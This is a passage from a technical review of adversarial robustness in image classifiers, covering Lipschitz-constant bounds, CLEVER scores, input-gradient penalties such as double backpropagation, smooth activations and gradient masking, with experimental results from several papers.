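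Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can apply the staircase when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 images and two ways of masking gradients. With BPDA, masking did not inflate the average score for random target classes, which was 0.356 for the plain network, 0.262 when they reduced the colours from 8 bits to 3, and 0.278 when they compressed the images as JPEGs.

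They also argued that CLEVER avoids saturation because it uses logits instead of softmax probabilities, and that its random samples are likely to fall outside any small flat region around the image.

The reply deals with the staircase but not with failures that go unnoticed. BPDA works only if the designer knows which component hides the gradient, and Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it. Using logits avoids saturation in the softmax, but not in sigmoids in the hidden layers. Weng and colleagues say that the score is reasonable "unless backpropagation fails", which is the case that worried Goodfellow. A high CLEVER score therefore needs to be checked with attacks, including some that don't use gradients.

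The same paper introduces a second-order CLEVER score, which combines the gradient at the image with the largest curvature found by sampling the ball. On a small CIFAR-10 network with random targets, the new score averaged 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original score and 0.264 for the CW attack. Like the original, it relies on sampling, so it can miss steep regions.

### Why layer-by-layer bounds are loose

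Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices never underestimates its Lipschitz constant, but the result can be far too high. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, calculated this product for networks with 9 to 34 layers and got values between $10^{12}$ and $10^{23}$. The largest gradients they observed on test images gave estimates mostly below 10, and 13.7 for one undefended network.

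The true global constant lies between the two figures. Small errors in each layer can account for much of the gap. If every layer's norm is twice as large as necessary, the bound for a 34-layer network is about 17 billion times too large. Finlay and colleagues consider their sampled values accurate enough because the values lead to sensible predictions of robustness. However, they computed gradients only at test images, and the slope could be much steeper a short distance away.

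The product is also easy to miscalculate. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network, multiplies each weight matrix by another set of factors. Finlay and colleagues found that, of four papers that used the product to control Lipschitz constants during training, only one had included these factors.

Some of the looseness comes from the networks' structure. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* illustrates this with the absolute value function, which two ReLU units can compute:

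$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The network's slope is never steeper than 1. In the L-infinity norm, the first layer has norm 1 and the second has norm 2, so their product is 2. The product overestimates the maximum slope because it allows for both units being active at once, which never happens.

The paper proves that if a ReLU network's product is $k$, then along any line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in slope and of the slopes at the two ends add up to at most $2k$. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at each end, for a total of 4, so no ReLU network can compute it with a product below 2. The function $\sin x$ also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no network with a finite product can match it everywhere.

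A penalty on the product therefore keeps a network from learning some functions, even ones that aren't steep. In the paper's MNIST experiments, increasing the penalty at first raised the perturbation size that the network was guaranteed to withstand, but stronger penalties reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped improving the guarantee.

A tighter method considers two layers together and finds the combination of active and inactive ReLUs that gives the steepest slope. For $|x|$, this bound is exactly 1. The bound can still be too large, because there may be no input that produces that combination. The paper gives another function whose slope is at most 1 but for which the bound is 2.

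### Tighter bounds for a small ball

Restricting the bound to a small ball rules out many of these impossible combinations. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, calculate the range of each unit's input over the ball. If a ReLU's input stays positive throughout, its slope is 1, and if the input stays negative, the slope is 0. Their method passes this information from layer to layer and solves a small optimisation problem at each one. This gives a guaranteed upper bound, and the computing time is roughly proportional to the number of layers.

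A local Lipschitz bound depends heavily on the size of the ball it covers. For a 30-layer network with random weights, the product of the layer norms was about 30 billion, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. Xu and Sivaranjani's most accurate method gave a bound of 1.8 million for an L2 radius of 5, 85,000 for a radius of 0.2, and 0.009 for a radius of 0.04. At a radius of 0.00032, the bound matched the gradient norm at the centre, so it could not be tighter. For the larger balls, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from steeper slopes and how much from looseness in the bound.

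Xu and Sivaranjani also compared their bounds with attacks on two MNIST networks that had the same architecture and at least 98% accuracy. One was trained normally, and the other was trained with an added penalty on the gradients of its outputs. They bounded the local constant around 20 images and ran a 40-step L2 PGD attack on the test set with the same radii. The constants below are averages over the 20 images.

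| L2 radius | Constant, ordinary | Constant, penalised | Attack failures, ordinary (%) | Attack failures, penalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65 | 4.25 |
| 1/4 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 4.60 | 2.70 |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04 | 1.90 |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95 | 1.87 |

An "attack failure" here is a failure of the network. The penalised network has a smaller Lipschitz constant and a lower failure rate at every radius, which Xu and Sivaranjani take as evidence that their estimates capture robustness. But a larger drop in the constant does not predict a larger drop in the failure rate. At a radius of 1/2, the penalised network's constant is 24% lower and it has fewer than half as many failures. At 1/256, its constant is 58% lower, but the failure rates are almost identical.

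The failure rates level off just below 2%, which is about the share of unperturbed images that a network with 98% accuracy gets wrong. So most of the failures at the smallest radii are probably ordinary mistakes, which a smaller Lipschitz constant can't prevent. The experiment also compares only two networks, which is enough to see that the constant and the failure rate moved in the same direction, but not how closely they are related.

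Even these tighter bounds greatly underestimate robustness. For the penalised network, they certified an average radius of 0.012, six times the radius from the product of the layer norms. Yet the network correctly classified more than 95% of test images under PGD with a radius of 0.5, about 40 times the certified average. A stronger attack might narrow this gap but is unlikely to close it.

### Searching for the steepest slope

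A search replaces random sampling with gradient steps. Starting near an image, it looks for the point $x'$ in the ball that makes the ratio

$$\frac{\|f(x') - f(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

as large as possible, where $f$ is the network's vector of outputs. Every ratio it finds is a genuine slope, so the result is a lower bound on the local constant. With the same amount of computation, a search should find steeper slopes than random sampling.

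A gradient-based search for a local Lipschitz constant can fail for the same reason as a PGD attack. PGD looks for a nearby point where the loss is high, and the search looks for one where the outputs have changed a lot. If gradient masking makes one of them fail, the other will probably fail too, and the network will appear both smooth and robust. Agreement between the estimated constant and accuracy under PGD is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with accuracy under an attack that doesn't use gradients.

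There is nonetheless a good theoretical reason to measure local constants. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that well-separated data allow a robust classifier. Petersen and Zech have a similar theorem for two classes and the training points only, while this one covers any number of classes and all possible inputs. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. The classifier gives each class a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by $r$, and chooses the class with the lowest score. At an input from class $i$, the score for class $i$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of $1/r$, so after a move of less than $r$, the score for class $i$ is still below 1, the others are still above 1, and the prediction is the same.

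In the paper's four image datasets, $r$ is much larger than the usual attack budgets. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* likewise reports that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in L2 from the nearest image of another class, so a classifier could in principle protect them up to a distance of 2.29. In experiments by Finlay and colleagues, PGD fooled an undefended network at a median distance of only 0.09. Smoother, more robust classifiers are therefore possible on these data, but ordinary training evidently doesn't find them.

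### Comparisons between networks

Finlay and colleagues tested whether gradient norms predict how much more robust one network is than another. The average gradient norm of the loss was 3.3 times smaller in a defended network than in an undefended one, and the maximum was 9 times smaller. The defended network's median adversarial distance was 5 times larger, which is between these two factors, as they had expected. The test is weak because any factor between 3.3 and 9 would have counted as a success.

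Their results for ResNeXt-34, a convolutional network, allow a better comparison. The table shows the median L2 distance at which PGD succeeded, and the largest gradient norms on the test set for the loss and for the model's steepest single output.

| Dataset | Training | Median distance | Largest loss gradient | Largest output gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.09 | 85.21 | 13.70 |
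| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.18 | 35.77 | 6.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | One-step L2 attack | 0.30 | 32.13 | 5.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 attack, Lipschitz penalty and tanh layer | 0.56 | 9.22 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 0.047 | 93.83 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.081 | 34.60 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | One-step L2 attack | 0.086 | 44.81 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | L2 attack, Lipschitz penalty and tanh layer | 0.136 | 17.97 | 0.35 |

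On CIFAR-10, both gradient measures rank the four networks in the same order as the attack does. On CIFAR-100, they reverse the order of the FGSM and L2 networks, although these two differ little in adversarial distance. A maximum depends on a single test image, so some noise is expected.

The gradients are less useful for predicting the size of an improvement. On CIFAR-10, training with the L2 attack instead of FGSM reduced the largest loss gradient by only 10% but increased the median distance by two thirds. From the first CIFAR-100 network to the last, the largest loss gradient fell by a factor of 5.2, while the median distance rose by a factor of 2.9.

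Comparisons across datasets are even less reliable. The ordinary CIFAR-100 network has a largest output gradient of 1.89, close to the 1.32 of the most heavily defended CIFAR-10 network, yet its median adversarial distance is one-twelfth as large. It has to distinguish ten times as many classes, so its margins may be smaller. It also misclassifies more than a fifth of the test images without any attack, which lowers the median.

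The scale of the outputs may also affect the comparison. The most heavily defended networks have a tanh layer just before the softmax, which limits the size of the logits and could reduce the gradients without moving the decision boundary. Gradient masking is a less likely explanation for the longer distances, because Finlay and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't use gradients and found that PGD was stronger on every network.

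CLEVER scores have similar problems when the architecture changes. The average L2 results of Weng and colleagues for three ImageNet networks with random target classes were:

| Network | CW attack distance | CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. The attack distances differ by less than 10%, so their order may not mean much, but the CLEVER scores suggest large differences that the attack did not find.

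A small change to an architecture can raise its CLEVER score even though attacks succeed at smaller distances. Weng and colleagues tested a defence that caps the output of each ReLU. On MNIST, it raised the average L2 CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833, and they concluded that the network had become more resilient. But the average distance at which the CW attack succeeded fell from 1.500 to 1.337. A capped ReLU is flat above its cap as well as below zero, so CLEVER's random samples may land more often where the gradient is small. On CIFAR-10, the score and the attack distance both fell, and Weng and colleagues correctly judged the defence ineffective.

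The margin can affect the certified radius far more than the Lipschitz constant does. For Xu and Sivaranjani's penalised MNIST network, the Lipschitz bound at a radius of 1/2 was 59.96 for all 20 images, but the certified radius ranged from 0.00017 to 0.017. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the margins and does not appear in the Lipschitz bounds.

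## Experiments that penalise the input gradient during training

Networks with smaller gradients are usually more robust, but the training that shrank their gradients may have protected them in some other way. A more direct test is to penalise the gradient norm in the training loss and then measure robustness with an attack.

### Double backpropagation

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced such a penalty in 1991, long before anyone studied adversarial examples in deep networks. They hoped that a network whose loss reacted less to small input changes would generalise better. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the original squared error with cross-entropy and tested the penalty as a defence. Their training loss for one image is

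$$L(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To minimise it, the optimiser needs to know how the input gradient changes as the weights move, which is a second derivative. Double backpropagation computes it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards to the pixels to get the input gradient, keeping a record of every operation.
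3. Square the entries of the gradient, add them up and add the result to the loss.
4. Work backwards through everything recorded so far, this time to the weights.

A small gradient penalty doesn't guarantee a robust network, because training can also reduce the penalty by making the network more confident without moving its decision boundary. Only an attack can show whether the penalty has done more than raise the network's confidence.

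Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and on notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. They attacked each network with FGSM examples made on that network and on the others. The penalised networks were the most resistant to examples made on other networks when the perturbations were large. At perturbation sizes of 0.3 or less, networks trained on FGSM examples were sometimes slightly more resistant. On SVHN, combining the two defences worked better than either alone.

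However, the penalised networks were vulnerable when the attack used their own gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose the penalty strength by accuracy on adversarial examples made using other networks, and all their accuracy figures come from one-step attacks. By present standards, these results are weak evidence of robustness.

A study with 11 people gives some reason to think that the penalty did more than raise confidence, because attacks on penalised networks more often had to change what the picture looked like. Participants were shown MNIST digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a different digit. They chose that wrong digit as the most plausible label in 16.4% of cases for networks trained with a variant of the penalty, compared with 2.0% for ordinary networks.

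The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while FGSM training roughly tripled it.

### One-step adversarial training as a gradient penalty

FGSM training and gradient penalties look like different defences, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that they are the same to first order. Suppose that a network trains on the average of the loss at the original image and the loss at an altered copy, whose perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss as much as the budget allows. By the first-order formula, the loss at the copy is about $L(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q$, so

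$$\tfrac12\big(L(x) + L(x+\delta)\big) \approx L(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q .$$

In the earlier three-coordinate example, an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 raised the loss by 0.06, so the average of the original and attacked losses is 0.03 higher than the original loss. The penalty, half the budget times the gradient's L1 norm of 0.6, is also 0.03. FGSM training therefore approximates penalising the L1 norm of the gradient, and training on L2 attacks approximates penalising its L2 norm.

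The equivalence also explains why FGSM training needs no second derivatives. It evaluates the loss at the original input and a nearby altered copy, and the difference between the two losses measures the slope. When the optimiser lowers the loss at the altered copy, it also lowers this slope.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues identify the L2 case with double backpropagation, although the usual formula squares the norm and theirs does not. Finlay and Oberman derived the squared version from a different attacker, who can move the image any distance $t$ but has $t^2/(2\tau)$ subtracted from the gain. The first-order gain is $t\|g\|$, where $g$ is the input gradient, so the attacker does best at $t = \tau\|g\|$, for a net gain of $\tau\|g\|^2/2$. This attacker moves the image further where the loss is steeper. Accordingly, a squared penalty gives the most weight to reducing the largest gradients.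 Lowering a norm from 10 to 9 reduces its square by 19, while lowering one from 1 to 0 reduces its square by only 1.

Training on FGSM examples approximates an input-gradient penalty only when the perturbation budget is small. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained networks on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, and the resulting input gradients were about as large as those of ordinary networks. If the approximation still held at that budget, FGSM training would have made the gradients smaller.

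### Several training methods on nearly one curve

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one convolutional ReLU network with six different methods, each at a range of strengths:

- an L1 or an L2 gradient penalty;
- training on one-step L-infinity or L2 attacks;
- PGD training with seven steps;
- a penalty on the gradients of the differences between logits, which Hein and Andriushchenko had proposed.

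For each network, they measured the average gradient norm on test images and its vulnerability to PGD attacks. Plotted against each other, these values fell on nearly a single curve, regardless of training method. Each gradient penalty also gave results close to those of training on the corresponding one-step attack at the same strength. All the methods gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, except that the penalty on logit differences did worse at high strengths.

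The choice of norm for the penalty hardly mattered. Across the networks, the average L1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to the average L2 norm, so penalising either one reduced both. One would expect this proportionality if the entries of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size.

The experiment is an intervention: the researchers set the strength of the penalty, and vulnerability fell as they raised it. The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the methods are so similar. Four of them form two pairs, with the methods in each pair equivalent to first order, and the L1 and L2 versions are almost interchangeable. PGD training is the most independent because it recomputes the gradient at each step, but over a small enough distance the gradient barely changes, so PGD does much the same as FGSM.

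The attack budget was small, at 0.5% of the pixel range. This is about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. The single curve shows that gradient size largely determines vulnerability to tiny perturbations for one architecture on one dataset, but not how far that relationship extends.

### Why the penalty seemed weak on large datasets

By 2019, several groups had tried gradient penalties, but none had matched multi-step adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman attributed the method's poor reputation partly to earlier defences based on small gradients, which had turned out to mask the gradients and led researchers to distrust the whole approach. They also blamed double backpropagation, which required too much computation for large networks.

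To reduce the cost, they replaced the exact gradient norm with a finite difference. They computed the direction $v$ of the input gradient, treated it as fixed, moved the image a short distance $h = 0.01$ along it, and penalised

$$\left(\frac{L(x + h v) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Penalising the difference in loss between two points needs only ordinary backpropagation and was about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. It also discourages the loss from curving upwards between the points, because that curvature makes the difference larger than the gradient alone would give.

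Finlay and Oberman tested each network with four attacks, one of them gradient-free, and counted the most successful attack on each image. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, the more strongly penalised network had a robust accuracy of 81.5%, close to the 83.2% of a network trained on seven-step attacks of that size. At 8/255, it reached 41.3%, while a network trained on attacks of that size reached 54.0%. The penalised network took 5 hours to train, and the adversarially trained ones took 11 to 12. It was also more accurate on unaltered images than the network trained at 8/255, with 91.0% against 83.7%.

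The ImageNet results were much weaker. Finlay and Oberman counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. Even by this lenient measure, their best penalised ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 47.2% at 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255. Its penalty used the L2 norm, which isn't the natural choice against L-infinity attacks. They didn't have the computing resources to train an ImageNet network on multi-step attacks for comparison, so the experiment showed that the penalty could run at this scale but didn't show that it was competitive.

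### A vision transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the exact penalty in 2024 and applied it to the Swin-B transformer. They minimised

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$, the factor that converts the budget to standardised pixel units. The ratio of the two weights is 1.5. To first order, then, this is like training only on attacked images with a budget of 6/255, although the network never sees an attacked image.

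All three networks in the table have the same architecture. The two defended ones started from the same kind of ordinary pretrained network and trained for 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Robust at 1/255 (%) | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
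| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

Training with the gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, with 63% of the compute. The penalty takes less compute because it needs five passes through the network per batch, while three-step PGD training needs eight: two for ordinary training and two for each attack step.

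The gap between the two defended networks is 0.4 percentage points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. A first-order defence should do worse by comparison as the budget grows. The gap at small budgets may be an underestimate, because the adversarially trained network was trained on attacks of 4/255 and might have done better at 1/255 if trained at that budget. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

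Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking, which is a concern given the history of small-gradient defences. Doubling the number of attack steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks to AutoAttack lowered it by 0.08 points. Adversarial examples made on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, whereas PGD on the penalised network's own gradients reduced it to 54%. If the penalty had only masked the gradients, the transferred examples should have lowered accuracy more than PGD did.

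FGSM training is equivalent to the penalty to first order, but it did not do as well. On the same transformer, it worked about as well as the penalty for about 43 passes through the data, and then its robustness collapsed. By pass 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but fewer than 10% under 100-step PGD. FGSM training lowers the loss at the end of one long step, and a network can achieve this by making the loss curve along the way, without becoming robust in the surrounding region. The exact penalty acts on the slope at the image itself, so curving the loss farther away doesn't reduce it. The collapse is a further sign that the equivalence breaks down at perturbation budgets of practical size.

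The same method also came close to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where a small ResNet reached 39.6% robust accuracy with it and 42.1% with adversarial training. That baseline is low, though. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which is much larger, scores 75.3%.

### Smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier failures mainly to ReLU. Modern vision transformers use GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape. To isolate the effect of the activation function, the researchers took a pretrained ResNet-50, made copies with GeLU or SiLU, which is also smooth, and briefly retrained them all. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty and, separately, with three-step PGD. They tested the models using AutoAttack at 4/255.

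| Training | Activation | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Three-step PGD | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Three-step PGD | GeLU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| Three-step PGD | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and only one point under adversarial training.

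Their explanation is that gradient descent needs the penalty to change smoothly as the weights change, and with ReLU it doesn't. Consider a single unit that computes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$. Its input gradient is $vw$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off. A small change in $b$ can switch the unit off and make the input gradient zero, but the derivative of $vw$ with respect to $b$ is zero, so the optimiser's update doesn't account for the jump. With GeLU or SiLU, the unit's slope changes gradually with $b$, so the derivative reflects the change and the optimiser can use it.

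The ReLU network's ordinary accuracy of 17% shows that the training itself failed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether small gradients protect ReLU networks. Robust ReLU networks with small gradients do exist, since adversarial training produces them, but they are hard to obtain by penalising the input gradient.

Other experiments suggest that ReLU is an obstacle only under some conditions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and Finlay and Oberman, trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 that still benefited from a penalty. Finlay and Oberman's use of a finite difference may have helped, since it compares the loss at two separate points and so includes the effect of any unit that switches between them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed under a strong penalty unless training used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a very low initial learning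 rate.

The smoothest activation is not necessarily the best. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends, measured by its largest second derivative. This is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GeLU, and it grows without bound as a smooth activation approaches ReLU. In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when this value was between 4 and 10, well above the values for the standard smooth functions. They ran each setting only once, and they used adversarial training throughout, so the best activation for a gradient penalty could be different.

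### Controlling the direction of the gradient

When plotted as an image, the input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, while that of a robust network looks like a sketch of the input image, with the large entries along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of the gradient at each pixel and the strength of the edge there, both on a logarithmic scale. It was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained versions.

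They then tested whether this pattern could itself make a network robust. In place of the norm penalty, they rewarded the network for high cosine similarity between the gradient of one logit and a map of the image's edges. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the reward did not depend on the gradient's norm. The resulting Swin-B reached 76.80% accuracy and 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

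This appears to contradict the view that the gradient's size is what matters. To first order, it shouldn't work, because an L2 attacker with budget $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$ whichever way $g$ points. Direction makes some difference for an L-infinity attacker, because a gradient concentrated on fewer pixels has a smaller L1 norm for the same L2 norm. But the effect is modest. Concentrating an evenly spread gradient on a quarter of the pixels only halves its L1 norm, whereas adversarial training shrinks the gradient norm of an ImageNet network by a factor of 50 or more.

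A more likely explanation is that edge alignment shrinks the loss gradient indirectly. For each image, the method samples a class, with more probable classes under the network's prediction sampled more often, and aligns that class's logit gradient with the edge map. Every class has the same map, so training pushes the gradients of all the probable classes in the same direction. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of differences between logit gradients. Two logit gradients of length 10 differ by a vector of length about 14 if they are at right angles, but are identical if they point in the same direction.

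Measuring the edge-aligned network's gradient norm would test this explanation, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' tables don't include it. Until someone measures it, the 35.02% result can't count as evidence that a network can be robust without small gradients.

Two failed variants show that having the gradient in the right place isn't enough for robustness. Aligning the gradient of the loss instead of a logit made no progress in training, and the similarity was still zero after 27 passes through the data. Aligning only the absolute size of the logit gradient at each pixel succeeded in training, but the network wasn't robust. Its gradient lay along the edges as intended, but the sign flipped rapidly from one pixel to the next.

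*DeepDefense* (2025) also constrains direction, by making the loss gradient parallel to the image itself. A perturbation at right angles to the image then has no first-order effect on the loss, and the paper's main notion of robustness is resistance to such perturbations. But an attacker can instead brighten or darken the image, which moves it along the gradient. For a given L2 budget, the loss then rises as much as it would if the gradient had the same L2 norm but pointed in any other direction.

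### Is size the cause?

It follows from calculus that, for a small enough perturbation, the size of the input gradient determines how far an attacker can raise the loss. The experiments tested whether this still holds at the perturbation sizes people care about, and whether training can make the gradient small without ruining the classifier. Both are largely true for smooth networks on ImageNet, where penalising the gradient on unaltered images raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from zero to 52%.

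None of these experiments changed only the gradient's size. The norm penalty also aligned the gradient with the image's edges, as much as adversarial training did, and edge alignment may have changed the norm. Some of the effect attributed to each property could therefore be due to the other. The first-order formula is a reason to attribute most of the effect to size, since it explains why small gradients protect a model and gives no comparable reason for edge alignment.

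The penalised and adversarially trained transformers had the same mean L2 gradient norm at the image, so average gradient size also can't explain the gap of a few points in their robust accuracy. The gap must come from how the norms are spread over the images, from the margins, or from the shape of the loss further from the image.

### The method's standing in 2026

Gradient penalties have not replaced adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 30 networks on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, none newer than 2024. The best has a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255 and builds on an adversarially trained Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B.

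*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 robust classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Two of them, from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, scored 53.1% (Swin-B) and 55.5% (Swin-L) under AutoAttack. The best competitors with the same architectures scored 57.7% and 62.3%. Reznik and colleagues don't say how the two networks were trained, so the results may not reflect the gradient penalty alone, but they are consistent with a gap of about five points that hasn't closed.

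In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) describe adversarial training as the standard for judging new defences, and list gradient penalties among the substitutes that need less computation. Their own substitute penalises the network's response along a few sensitive directions, which they calculate from the weights and the hidden units' values without computing an input gradient. On MNIST, it matched 40-step PGD training against L2 perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's norm, and three-step training up to 2%. Beyond those sizes it did worse, much as the gradient penalty did on ImageNet.

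## Models with small gradients that are still easy to fool

A network's input gradients can shrink while its decision boundary stays where it is, so a smaller gradient norm alone doesn't mean the network is harder to fool.

### One boundary, three gradient norms

Take a two-class linear classifier whose weight vector has an L2 norm of 1, and an image that it classifies correctly at a distance of 2 from the boundary. Multiply its logits by a positive number $a$. The margin at the image is then $2a$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2a})$, and the gradient norm is

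$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2 = \frac{a}{1 + e^{2a}} .$$

The multiplier doesn't change any decision, so the boundary stays at a distance of 2. The "predicted distance" below is the L2 budget at which the first-order formula gives a loss of $\log 2$, where the two classes tie.

| Multiplier $a$ | Probability of the correct class | Loss-gradient norm | Predicted distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
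| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 2.01 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 4.75 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000002 | 34 million | 2 |

The gradient norm is small at both ends of the table, for different reasons. When $a$ is 0.01, the logits barely change with the input, but the loss is so close to $\log 2$ that the prediction is nearly right. When $a$ is 10, the logits change steeply with the input, but the softmax probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the loss is nearly flat.

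For a correctly classified point at any distance $d$ from the boundary, multiplying the norm by the distance gives

$$d\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2 = \frac{ad}{1 + e^{ad}} ,$$

which depends only on the margin $ad$. It peaks at about 0.278, when the margin is about 1.28, so the gradient norm never exceeds about $0.278/d$. A norm of 5 therefore puts the boundary within 0.056 of the point. A small norm gives no such information: with $a = 0.001$, a point only 0.01 from the boundary has a norm of 0.0005. In this model, a large gradient means that the boundary is near, and a small gradient means nothing.

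Even the first half of that rule can fail in a deep network, where a steep slope may level off before the boundary. It also applies only to correctly classified points. At a misclassified point, the norm grows without limit as $a$ increases.

The tiny gradient in the last row would mislead someone reading a histogram of gradient norms, but it does not weaken FGSM or PGD. FGSM and L-infinity PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, and L2 PGD divides the gradient by its norm. Unless the gradient is too small to represent in floating point, these attacks work as well at $a = 10$ as at $a = 1$.

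With more than two classes, the scale of the logits also affects the gradient's direction. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) gives some training images more weight than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that models trained this way looked more robust under ordinary PGD than they were. The paper's attack multiplies the logits by a constant, such as 10, before the softmax, which strengthens the gradient. This doesn't change which logit is highest, so it doesn't affect whether an image counts as misclassified.

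This probably helps because small logits spread the gradient over too many classes. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 0.3, its nearest rival 0.2 and each of the other eight 0. The nearest rival has only 13% of the wrong classes' total probability, so the attack pushes mainly towards classes that are harder to reach. Multiplying the logits by ten raises that share to 48%.

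*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that training at a high temperature brings "enormous robustness against gradient-based untargeted adversarial attacks". The softmax divides every logit by the temperature, so a network trained at a temperature of 10 needs logits ten times as large to reach the same loss as at the usual temperature of 1. If an attacker then computes the loss at a temperature of 1, the network is in the same position as the network in the last row of the table. Resistance to attacks on the cross-entropy loss is therefore weak evidence that high-temperature training moves the boundary.

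### When the gradient rounds to zero

The 32-bit number format used for most neural networks loses precision below about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. With two classes, the probability of the wrong class falls below that when the margin exceeds about 87, which happens in the linear example once $a$ passes 44. If the software rounds this probability to zero, the whole gradient becomes exactly zero and gives PGD no direction to follow.

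Croce and Hein showed that a published CIFAR-10 defence had small gradients but was still easy to fool. With an L-infinity budget of 0.031, the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD had little success. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax made PGD much more effective.

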